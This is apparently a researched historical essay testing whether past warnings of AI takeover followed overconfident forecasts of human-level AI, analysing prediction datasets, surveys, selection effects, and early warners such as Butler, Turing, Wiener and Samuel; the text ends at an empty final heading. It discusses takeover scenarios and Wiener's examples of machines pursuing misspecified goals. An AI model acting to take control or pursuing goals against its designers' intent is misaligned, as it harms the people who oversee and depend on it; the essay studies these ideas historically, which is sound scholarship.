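# Did past warnings of AI takeover track overconfident capability forecasts?

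## What would it take to show that takeover warnings followed overconfident forecasts?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems rather than humans hold decisive control over human affairs, whether or not humans survive. A takeover warning is a public statement that takeover, or human extinction through AI, is a serious possibility and a bad one. People have warned of something like takeover for more than a century. Since the 1950s, people have also predicted when human-level AI would arrive, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Researchers call such a forecast a timeline, and a "short" timeline puts the arrival soon after the forecast. Ideally a timeline spreads probability over many years, but many forecasters have given a single year or a phrase like "within a generation". Many of the early dates passed without human-level AI, and some people suspect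 that the warnings resulted from these mistaken forecasts.

A good deal of evidence supports the suspicion that takeover warnings followed overconfident forecasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told an audience that thinking machines already existed and would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Ten years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosion" of intelligence, and in 1962 he guessed that it would come in 1978. Muehlhauser (2016), who read the original texts of many such predictions, puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Good's explosion is still central to many takeover arguments, so in at least this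 case, an idea behind the warnings came from someone who also made a failed forecast.

Takeover warnings and overconfident forecasts might share a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works, as well as mistaken dates. *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (TRANSCEND Media Service, 2015) is Edward Moore Geist's review of *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of machines far cleverer than people. Geist argued that AI's pioneers had expected a few powerful methods of inference to produce intelligence. Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver on that idea, but it did badly on practical problems, most of which nobody could fully specify. By the 1970s, researchers had concluded that intelligent programs depended mainly on knowledge. On Geist's account, Bostrom's runaway machine relies on the assumption they had already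 abandoned. Geist's technical evidence is dated because it comes from the last century's hand-programmed systems, while AI now mostly means neural networks that learn from huge volumes of data. His historical claim that those who feared AI inherited the pioneers' optimism is still worth testing.

### Three claims

The suspicion bundles together three claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the others:

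a) At any one time, the people with short timelines were the ones who warned.

b) Warnings were commoner when AI was booming than when it was out of favour.

c) The warners' forecasts were overconfident, and not merely early.

Suppose the people with the shortest timelines are those promoting AI, who have an incentive to sound optimistic, while those who warn of takeover expect human-level AI fifty years later. Then (a) is false. Warnings could still cluster during booms, because editors want articles about AI when it is in the news, so (b) would hold. And (c) would be true if the people giving warnings were far too confident in their forecasts, even though their timelines were long.

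Testing claim (a) requires checking whether warners gave earlier dates for human-level AI than equally well-informed people who did not warn, in the same years and in answer to much the same question. That warners expected it soon means little if everybody around them did too. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists provides a rough baseline for the early 1970s. According to the figures Muehlhauser gives, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Someone who warned in 1972 and expected such machines by 1985 was among the more optimistic quarter of the field, while someone who expected them in 2010 was near the middle. Claim (a) holds if warners' dates cluster at the early end in one period after another, and fails if their dates are spread like everyone else's or are later.

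Claim (b) would be supported by a rise during booms in the proportion of writing on AI that warns. A rise in the number of warnings would not be enough, because people write more about AI in every tone during a boom. The best evidence against (b) would be a steady run of warnings through the years when AI had little funding. Even a clear correlation would not show whether the boom caused the warnings or the warnings caused the boom. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, complains that people who proclaimed an imminent transformation gave AI companies "essentially free publicity", which would make the warnings a cause of the boom. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, describes an earlier use of alarm to raise funds. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum toured American departments to raise the alarm about a Japanese computing project,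 and large American programmes followed. He was warning about Japanese industry rather than AI takeover, but takeover warnings could be used to raise funds in the same way.

### Why a missed date is weak evidence

Overconfidence means giving a date or an outcome more probability than the evidence warranted, so a forecast can miss without being overconfident. In 1965 I. J. Good called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century. If that means 60%, a sensible forecaster should be wrong about four in ten such statements, so this miss is only weak evidence that Good was overconfident.

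The usual test for overconfidence is calibration, which means collecting everything a group of people said with 60% confidence and seeing whether about 60% of it happened. This is hard to do for human-level AI because all the forecasts are about one event. If twenty people had each given 60% to human-level AI by 2000, they would all have been wrong together, which is closer to one failure than to twenty. Many forecasters also gave no probabilities. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, collected "dramatic and overconfident predictions" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction through AI, and openly called the examples cherry-picked. Such a list of misses is a reason to look into (c), but it can't settle the matter without the hits and the cautious forecasts.

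The other approach is to ask what a careful person could have known at the time, which is hard because hindsight makes every failure look obvious. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) did this for the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. They judged the proposal wildly inaccurate, but also the most reliable estimate available by the standards of 1955. The proposers had a record of solving hard problems with simple models and had divided this one up sensibly, but they lacked humility. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected to build AI on such machines was assuming that most of the brain's processing is waste.

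Muehlhauser ran a similar exercise for the 1960s and judged the optimists more harshly. After less than 15 hours of study, mostly in the company of enthusiasts, Muehlhauser "very well might have been swept up", but after more than 40 hours would probably have sided with doubters such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. This was especially so after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long and largely correct critique of the field's methods. I think the two verdicts are consistent if confidently predicting an early date was excusable in 1955 but no longer in 1967. Testing (c) therefore requires knowing the year of each warning and which doubts had already been published.

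### The danger and the date

Takeover warnings are usually conditional. Armstrong and colleagues separate forecasts of dates from conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, then so will Y", and either can be wrong without the other. Conditional risk is the probability of takeover or extinction if people build human-level AI. Risk by a date is the probability that takeover or extinction happens before a given year, so it also depends on how soon people build such AI.

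Two people might agree that human-level AI would carry a 10% risk of takeover but disagree about when it will arrive, with one giving an 80% chance by 2050 and the other 20%. If takeover would follow soon after arrival, their risks by 2050 are about 8% and 2%, a fourfold gap that comes entirely from their timelines. If 2050 came without human-level AI, the first person's timeline would look bad, but nobody would have learned whether the 10% was right, because it applied only if human-level AI arrived.

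The two probabilities are not fully separate, and Geist's argument applies where they overlap. Someone who thinks intelligence comes down to a few clever tricks will expect human-level AI soon, and will also expect it to surpass humans quickly once it exists. If that premise is wrong, it undermines both estimates. But a critic who treats a missed date as evidence against the danger has to name the premise they share and show that the warner relied on it. In December 2025, *MIT Technology Review* ran a set of stories on "Hype Correction". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduced interviews for that set with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others on why they were still worried. Whether they were being stubborn or consistent depends on which of the two probabilities they had been worried about.

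### Why counting warners is not enough

Listing the people who warned in public and looking up their timelines is an unreliable test of (a), because people with short timelines may be more likely to speak publicly. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 forecasters have short timelines, and 30% of each group are worried about takeover. If half of the worried people with short timelines speak publicly, against a tenth of the other worried people, the list will contain 30 people with short timelines and 24 without, even though the two groups are equally likely to be worried.

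| | Forecasters | Worried | Share who speak publicly | Public warners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 200 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Longer timelines | 800 | 240 | 10% | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | | 54 |

Of the 54 public warners, 30 (56%) have short timelines, compared with only 20% of the forecasters. Worry and timelines are unrelated in this population, so the difference is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who speaks publicly. A historian who had only the list of warners would wrongly conclude that short timelines cause worry.

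Looking up the unworried speakers as well removes the false pattern here, because 30 of the 100 short-timeline speakers warn and so do 24 of the 80 others, which is 30% in both groups. But this depends on worried and unworried people being equally likely to speak. Suppose that unworried people with longer timelines see little reason to speak, and only one in 40 of them does. Then there are only 14 unworried long-timeline speakers, so warners make up 24 of the 38 speakers in that group, or 63%, and the same historian would wrongly conclude that *long* timelines cause worry.

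There are reasons to expect distortions of this kind. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, describes ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. AI Impacts also expects people to talk more about a danger that seems near. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* discusses who joins the field. Researchers working specifically on general intelligence gave median dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did, though expertise could explain some of that difference. The gap between public statements and surveys is smaller, less than a decade at the median, though AI Impacts calls this estimate very rough. The split between 50% and 10% in the example may well exaggerate the problem.

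People could also have good reason to worry more about takeover when they expect human-level AI sooner. Someone who thinks takeover is 10% likely regardless of when human-level AI arrives has more reason to worry if it is ten years away than if it is a hundred. In that case (a) would be true, but it would not show that anyone had been credulous.

### Booms and winters

AI has gone through several hype cycles, in which money, attention and expectations rise together and then fall. An AI winter is a period when funding and confidence drop. The conventional dates are roughly these:

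- **1956 to about 1973:** the first boom. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for much of the work. A critical report in 1966 dried up American money for machine translation.
- **About 1974 to 1980:** the "first AI winter". In Britain the Lighthill report of 1973 argued against funding the more ambitious research, and in the same year the US Congress barred ARPA from paying for work without a direct military use.
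- **About 1980 to 1987:** the second boom, in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 and the United States began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.
- **Late 1980s to about 2010:** a long winter. Companies found expert systems expensive to maintain, and the Pentagon gave up on its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987.
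- **2010s onward:** the third boom, which began with the revival of neural networks.

The 1970s winter is disputed. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh notes that membership of the main American AI interest group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. A few elite labs lost funding while the field as a whole grew. Haigh does not dispute the later slump. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM, references to AI in English-language books had fallen by 2010 to less than a third of their peak rate. Testing (b) on the 1970s therefore requires first deciding whether a winter means less funding for elite labs or less interest in AI overall.

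The 1980s can help show whether takeover warnings followed hype or short timelines. Muehlhauser thinks the AI boom of that decade was mostly about narrow commercial programs, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Money and attention increased, while timelines seem to have stayed long. Takeover warnings should therefore have risen in the 1980s if they followed the hype, but there is no particular reason to expect a rise if they followed short timelines.

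### The available evidence

Databases of past predictions cover the longest period. Armstrong and colleagues used one with 95 dated forecasts made between 1950 and 2012. These collections mostly don't record whether the forecaster was afraid of AI. They also draw heavily on a few groups. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in a related collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people interviewed for a single series in 2011 and 2012.

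Surveys suffer less from the selection problem, because people who would never write a book about AI will still answer a survey. But Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on timelines between the 1972 survey and 2005, a gap that covers the whole expert-systems boom and most of the AI winter that followed.

Archives and original texts can supply some of the missing evidence and correct widely repeated quotations. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter was careless, also calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do", but he included a passage about the jobs in which people would keep the advantage.

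Archives occasionally record capability forecasts and takeover fears together. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructs a 1972 meeting at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, where the British researcher Donald Michie gave participants a questionnaire that asked both when human-level machines would come and whether the risk of an eventual "take-over" was significant. According to Powell's documents, John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, spoke at the meeting, although an earlier history said he had refused to attend. The group was too small and selective to be a representative sample. Michie had picked its ten members largely from friends and fellow researchers, and only one, a Scottish banker, came from outside the field.

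## How wrong were the recorded forecasts of human-level AI?

The oldest recorded forecasts were decades too early, while at least half of all those collected are for years that have not yet come. The evidence for both statements comes largely from one spreadsheet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, commissioned the spreadsheet when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. According to Armstrong's *AI timeline prediction data*, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the entries and Kaj Sotala sorted them into categories. Muehlhauser, who later criticised the collection, helped commission it.

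Wang and Potter searched the literature and found 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012. They defined "prediction" broadly enough to include, for example, a philosophical argument that computers can't think because they don't have bodies (Armstrong 2012, *AI timeline predictions*). Only 95 of the 257 gave enough information to derive a date for human-level AI, and *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) is based on those 95.

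### How a sentence became a date

Very few of the forecasters gave a probability for a date, so Armstrong reduced each statement to one year. The paper calls this year a "median" estimate, even though most of the forecasters never gave a median. If someone gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2041" would become 2030. If someone gave a year with a 50% probability, Armstrong used that year. A survey of many experts counted as one forecast, using the median answer. Some people gave dates only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI. Armstrong did not adjust those dates, because there were few of either kind and roughly equal numbers of each.

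Dating a forecast like "within thirty years" required judgement, because it could be read as a range, with its midpoint fifteen years from the time of writing, or as a deadline thirty years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a starker example. People who expect AI "in about 100 years" and people who expect it "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, yet the midpoint rule could put their forecasts fifty years apart. The rule may also have helped to produce the paper's best-known result, a cluster of forecasts around twenty years ahead, since "within forty years" and "within fifty years" become twenty and twenty-five when read as ranges.

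Armstrong knew the choices were debatable and released a copy of the data without the estimates so that others could make their own. One entry is Armstrong's own 2007 forecast, which put AI in 2207. Armstrong classified it as a non-expert forecast and no longer stands by it.

### Twenty years away, in every decade

Armstrong and Sotala found that the forecasts varied wildly, with gaps of fifty years quite common. Armstrong and colleagues later put the standard deviation at 26 years, excluding dates beyond 2100. Even so, 34 of the 95 forecasts placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the forecast was made. A cynical explanation is that this interval suits forecasters because they get credit for working on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can check.

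Fifteen of the forecasts had failed by 2012, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how far ahead the failed forecasts had placed human-level AI, and the graph resembled those for the whole collection. They concluded that recent forecasts probably had the same biases as the failed ones.

This seems right as a point about reliability, because people who say "twenty years" in 1960, in 1985 and again in 2010 can't be responding to much evidence. But the 2010 forecast could still be correct. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, it will be exactly right, even though it came from the same habit that made the 1960 forecast fifty years too early. Fifteen failed forecasts are also very few for comparing the shapes of two graphs.

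The collection also has no forecasts from before the 1990s that looked more than fifty years ahead. Armstrong attributes this to early doubters tending to call AI impossible, which gives no date to plot, while later doubters were more inclined to say "in a century or two". The collection thus misses a view that was common at the time, since 42% of respondents to the 1972 survey expected a wait of more than fifty years.

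Armstrong and Sotala also had general reasons to expect poor forecasts. Research on expert judgement finds that people do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique tasks without it, and forecasters of human-level AI had no earlier arrival to learn from. They also distinguish "grind", which needs only money and hard work, from "insight", which needs new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody can predict when an insight will come. Many forecasters had only worked out when computers would match some property of the brain, such as its operations per second. That method gives a date for human-level AI only if no new ideas are needed, and the forecasters often didn't argue for that assumption.

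### The mistaken comparison with non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this result came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had eight columns for how the forecaster had arrived at the date, including one for "expert authority". That label was applied to 62 entries, exactly the number of experts in the paper, so the paper had apparently counted forecasts with this label as the expert forecasts.

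The label "expert" seems to have covered experts who gave their intuition without reasons and outsiders who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who offered an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* reporter behind the quotation that Minsky disowned, counted as an expert. Five people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, but by then Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the finding in their 2014 paper.

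Armstrong then redid the comparison with four groups that AI Impacts had drawn up: researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), other AI researchers, futurists, and everybody else. This time the groups differed. Among the AGI researchers, 54% of forecasts were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. Half of the forecasts in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8% of those from AGI researchers. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Still, they no longer support the original claim that expertise makes no visible difference, though forecasts of a decade or two remain common in every group except the last.

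### What AI Impacts changed

AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 entries to 65. Its editors removed survey results, duplicates, forecasts that the same person had repeated within ten years, and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. They also removed some data that looked biased in a way they could not correct, and added a few forecasts they knew of.

They then replaced Armstrong's single date with two. One is the earliest year for which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The other is the latest year for which it implies that such AI is less likely than not to exist. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only a "less likely than not" date, 2080. A statement that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gives only a "more likely than not" date, 3000. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both.

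On these readings, the median "more likely than not" date is 2037 and the median "less likely than not" date is 2033. Armstrong's own median was 2030 both before and after the editing, so removing about a third of the entries mattered less than how the remaining ones were read. Both averages are 2067, but they are close to useless because a few extreme forecasts pull them up, including one from 2012 that named the year 3012.

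The "more likely than not" dates also tend to be too late. Someone who privately expects human-level AI by 2020, but is asked only whether it will exist in 2060, will say yes, and the forecast will be recorded as 2060. AI Impacts therefore treats these dates as an upper bound, so the forecasters, if anything, expected human-level AI earlier than the median of 2037 suggests.

AI Impacts also checked whether forecasters had become more cautious, by correlating the date of each forecast with the number of years it looked ahead. The correlation would be zero if everyone since 1950 had predicted AI in thirty years, and strongly negative if everyone had predicted the same year, since later forecasts would then look less far ahead. It was 0.13, so the date of a forecast accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how far ahead people looked. This fits Armstrong and Sotala's view that AI is predicted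 to be about the same number of years away whenever the forecast is made. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for a trend to appear.

The six forecasts from before 1980 stand out because they all predicted human-level AI in less than 30 years, the median for the collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is one in 64, or 1.6%. That calculation treats the six as independent, which is doubtful for a field so small that its leading figures knew each other. It also leaves out contemporaries who thought AI was impossible or very far off and never published a date. Still, all six forecasts were too early, since they predicted dates before 2010.

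The medians show which groups gave the early dates. AI Impacts divides the forecasts at the year 2000. Each figure here is the median date by which a group thought human-level AI was more likely than not, with the number of forecasters in brackets.

| Forecast made | AGI researchers | Other AI researchers | Futurists | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | none | 1988 (7) | 2031 (8) | 2036 (3) | 2024 (18) |
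| 2000 onwards | 2033 (13) | 2051 (16) | 2030 (6) | 2101 (6) | 2042 (41) |

Before 2000, the AI researchers were more optimistic than the futurists, with a median forecast more than forty years earlier. This is partly because their forecasts were older. If people in every period tend to look about equally far ahead, those who wrote in the 1960s will name earlier years than those who wrote in the 1990s. After 2000 the order reverses, and the futurists' median is about two decades earlier than that of the AI researchers outside the AGI group. Each of the later groups has only six to sixteen people, and some of the earlier ones have fewer than six, so one or two different choices by the people who compiled the list could move several of these medians by years.

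### Public statements and surveys

Nearly everyone in the collection had chosen to speak publicly, so AI Impacts compared their dates with surveys of similar people. Four of its seven comparisons gave a single number for the difference. The survey median was later than the public statements by 23, 11 and 7 years in three of these, and 2 years earlier in the fourth. In the other three comparisons, the survey median fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts describes the overall gap as on the order of a decade.

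The largest gap comes from the weakest comparison, between a survey of people outside AI and the handful of "others" in the collection. Alexander Kruel's interviews from 2011 and 2012 count both as a survey and as public statements, so the two comparisons that include them partly compare people with themselves. The true gap may also be larger, because the surveys often asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, whereas a public statement may mention a later year only because that year was under discussion.

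AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* also supports this conclusion. It compares the whole collection of individual forecasts with surveys that were recent at the time. The individual forecasts had a median somewhere in the 2030s, while the surveys fairly reliably gave dates between 2040 and 2050.

Public forecasters of every kind seem to have predicted human-level AI about ten years earlier than surveys of their field did. This gap is a baseline for testing the suspicion that warnings came from people with short timelines. If a historian finds that people who warned in public named dates ten years earlier than a survey of their field did, the difference may have nothing to do with the warning.

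### Did people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

One theory holds that people predict that human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named it the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. If the theory were true, many of the predicted dates would be products of hope, which would be enough to explain the overconfidence.

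The data do not support the idea that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted date of AI with the forecaster's expected year of death for the 55 forecasts where they could estimate life expectancy. The two dates were within five years of each other in only 12 of the 55 (22%). In an earlier, rougher version, Sotala assumed that everyone lives to 80 and kept one forecast per person. Of 46 people, 19 expected AI within their lifetime and 27 after their death.

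AI Impacts also used age to test whether people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. If they did, older forecasters should expect AI sooner than younger ones, because they have fewer years left. The correlation between age and predicted years until AI was −0.017, which is practically zero. Younger people do more often expect to live to see AI, but they would do so even if age had no influence on forecasts, because they have more years left.

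This clears the forecasters of one motive only. Someone can still be overconfident for professional reasons, or because all their friends are.

### Whose forecasts are in the collection

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by where the forecasters came from and reported that about 70% came from three narrow groups. The earliest AI scientists made five of the forecasts before 1971. Another 18 came from futurists who met in the 1990s, many of them on Extropy Chat and SL4, two mailing lists where people discussed human enhancement and the idea of a technological "singularity". Kruel's interviews supplied 23 more. Muehlhauser's page gives 29 for the remainder, but that would make 75 in all. The figure should probably be 19, which brings the total to 65 and makes the three groups' share 46 of 65, or 71%, consistent with his "about 70%".

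The interviewees were varied and included a Fields medallist and a historian. But they answered roughly the same questions within a short period, so their answers are more like one small survey than 23 separate decisions to make a forecast public.

The people who compiled the list worked with MIRI, and their search favoured forecasts from MIRI's social network. MIRI had created the website LessWrong, where Kruel published most of the interviews, and MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky participated heavily in Extropy Chat. Muehlhauser suspects that compilers from other communities, such as machine learning, might have found a fairly different set of forecasts, and he came across several suitable ones that the list lacks. Much of the list also relies on second-hand accounts, which Muehlhauser often found to differ from the originals.

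Yudkowsky's circle was one of the places where people worried about extinction through AI, so a collection that draws heavily on it will contain a larger share of worried people than the field did. If those people also predicted unusually early dates for human-level AI, they would pull the medians earlier, and nobody could tell this from the medians alone.

The collection has almost no entries for some periods. Between 1971 and 1992 it contains three forecasts, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate for the human brain. Muehlhauser sees little connection between them and the excitement over expert systems, and thinks the 1980s boom was about commercial programs. The scarcity of forecasts fits that view, but the compilers may also have missed some. Three forecasts are too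 few to show whether people's timelines shortened when investment rose.

### How many of the dates have passed

By December 2026, between 9 and 29 of the 59 "more likely than not" dates in the table above had passed. At least nine had passed because the 18 forecasts from before 2000 have a median of 2024. At most 29 had passed because the median for the whole collection is 2037, so at least 30 of the dates are 2037 or later.

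At least six of the 18 older forecasts name dates that have not yet passed, since the median was 2031 for the early futurists and 2036 for the early "others". Of the 41 forecasts from 2000 onwards, at least 21 name 2042 or later.

The early AI researchers made the least accurate forecasts. At least four of the seven predicted human-level AI by 1988, so they are already off by at least 38 years.

It would be premature to call the forecasts from about 2000 to 2012 too early, because many of them give dates between 2025 and 2040. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 2009 forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in 2028 and still agreed with that date in 2012. In 2012, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter gave a date not much later than the 2030s. Armstrong and Sotala quote Kurzweil's long-standing prediction that a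 computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

Dates like these are much harder to dismiss as one more instance of "twenty years away" than they were when Armstrong and Sotala wrote. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, the kind of work Armstrong and Sotala had used as an example of insight that nobody can put a date on. They are still weaker at open-ended work, such as devising a new research method, than at work whose results somebody can check, so AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work has not arrived. But it could plausibly arrive within the range that the AGI researchers and futurists of the 2000s gave, in which case the other AI researchers' median of 2051 would have been too late.

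If the dates forecast in the 2000s prove correct, that would remove the simplest argument that those forecasters repeated the mistake of the 1960s, which is that their dates were wrong too. A correct date would not prove that a forecaster had good reasons for it, just as a missed date does not prove overconfidence.

### What the databases leave out

None of these analyses compares people who feared human-level AI with people who looked forward to it. The compilers chose their categories to study when people expected AI and how they had arrived at the date. Two people who predicted human-level AI by 2030 would have the same date and could easily both be labelled "futurist", even if one thought it would cure every disease and the other thought it might kill us all.

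A forecaster's group is a poor indicator of how worried they were about AI. "Futurist" covers both enthusiasts and people who were alarmed, and an AGI researcher might be trying to build AGI, make it safe, or both. The collection can show that the oldest forecasts were too early and that people who spoke in public named earlier dates than people who answered surveys. Finding out whether the worried forecasters were the ones who named early dates requires reading each person's forecast and warning together in the original text.

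## When did the people who warned of takeover before 1990 expect it?

Most of the well-known people who warned of takeover before 1990 either gave no date for it or thought it was far off. The clear exception is I. J. Good, who in 1959 guessed that machines able to start an intelligence explosion were about twenty years away. Herbert Simon and the young Marvin Minsky made the boldest forecasts, but they don't seem to have warned of takeover at the time. Minsky did warn of it in 1984, but by then he had stopped giving early dates.

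### Butler and Turing

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. He expected that this power would one day serve machines as intellect serves humans, and that humans would then live under machines as horses and dogs live under humans. He thought the machines would be kind masters, since they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He still called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved.

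Butler claimed to be certain that machines would take over but was vague about when. He wrote that their supremacy would come "in the course of ages", and the day when machines could breed without human help seemed to him "very remote". The letter is partly a joke, with a passage on the courtship of steam engines, so his certainty is hard to take at face value. He wrote it more than ninety years before the Dartmouth workshop, so the idea of takeover can't have begun with AI researchers' overconfident forecasts. He was extrapolating from the machinery of his own day, such as the giant steamship *Great Eastern*.

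Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon* in a talk from about 1951 called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He asked the audience to suppose, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. He argued that they would "outstrip our feeble powers" soon after machines began to think, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People should therefore expect them to take control "at some stage". Turing gave no date for when machines would begin to think.

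Turing came closer to giving a date in "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that if machines ever surpassed people, it would "almost certainly be within the next millennium". He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and much closer than that of pigs or rats overtaking us, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years.

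Secondary accounts often combine these talks with Turing's 1950 paper in the journal *Mind*, which makes it seem that he expected a takeover soon after 2000, though he never said so. In the paper he predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", and he forecast how well a machine could imitate a person during five minutes of questioning. In a 1952 radio discussion he thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance in such a test with no questions barred.

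Whether Turing was warning anyone is debatable. Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presents his remarks as satire on the newspapers of the time, which told readers that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control". The essay quotes Turing calling the danger "remote" but omits "not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety". He was probably teasing his listeners, but his comparison of machines with pigs and rats only works if machines are the more serious threat.

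Turing's BBC talk was one of five by British computer pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, read the surviving transcripts and found repeated reassurances that the work would not lead to the "electronic brains" of popular journalism. Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing was the exception in taking the idea of thinking machines seriously, and he also raised the danger. He differed from a colleague like Hartree in what he thought computers could eventually do, but his timeline was not short, so his warning doesn't support the idea that warnings came from people with short timelines.

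### Wiener against Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought that machines could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued that a program that adjusts its own strategy from experience can reach decisions by steps its designer does not follow. Such a program also works much faster than people, so by the time they understand what it is doing, it may be too late to stop it.

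One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before anybody noticed. Another is a machine trained on war games to direct a nuclear war. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that "we had better be quite sure" the purpose we put into a machine is the one we actually want.

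Wiener wrote that the catastrophe Butler had foreseen "comes nearer and nearer" as machines improve. But he expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level "for a long time at least". He declined to predict when a computer would play master-level chess, and only reported that friends working on the problem expected it in 10 to 25 years. They were right, since a machine called Belle reached master level in 1983.

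Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in the same journal, *Science*, a few months later. Wiener had cited learning programs like Samuel's checkers program as evidence, saying they could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel answered that "a machine is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

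Samuel took seriously what computers might do. In a *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported that Samuel thought businessmen might be talking problems over with computers in "twenty years or so", almost as they did with their employees. Samuel also expected people to write programs that would tell one machine how to design a more powerful one. I. J. Good thought this step would set off an intelligence explosion, but Samuel thought people would remain in charge because they would first have to understand the process well enough to program it.

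Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. This forecast was reassuring and extremely confident. People who dismissed the danger could also be careless with numbers. Burck added an estimate by others that duplicating the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, but his own figures (10 billion cells at 5 cents each, with an average of 100 connections per cell at 1 cent each) come to about $10.5 billion.

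Wiener and Samuel disagreed about whether people could keep control of machines that learn, but not much about dates, and Samuel was more willing to name one. Samuel's main premise looks weaker now, because engineers train neural networks to do many things that nobody knows how to program step by step, so people can build a capability without first understanding it.

### Good's moving date

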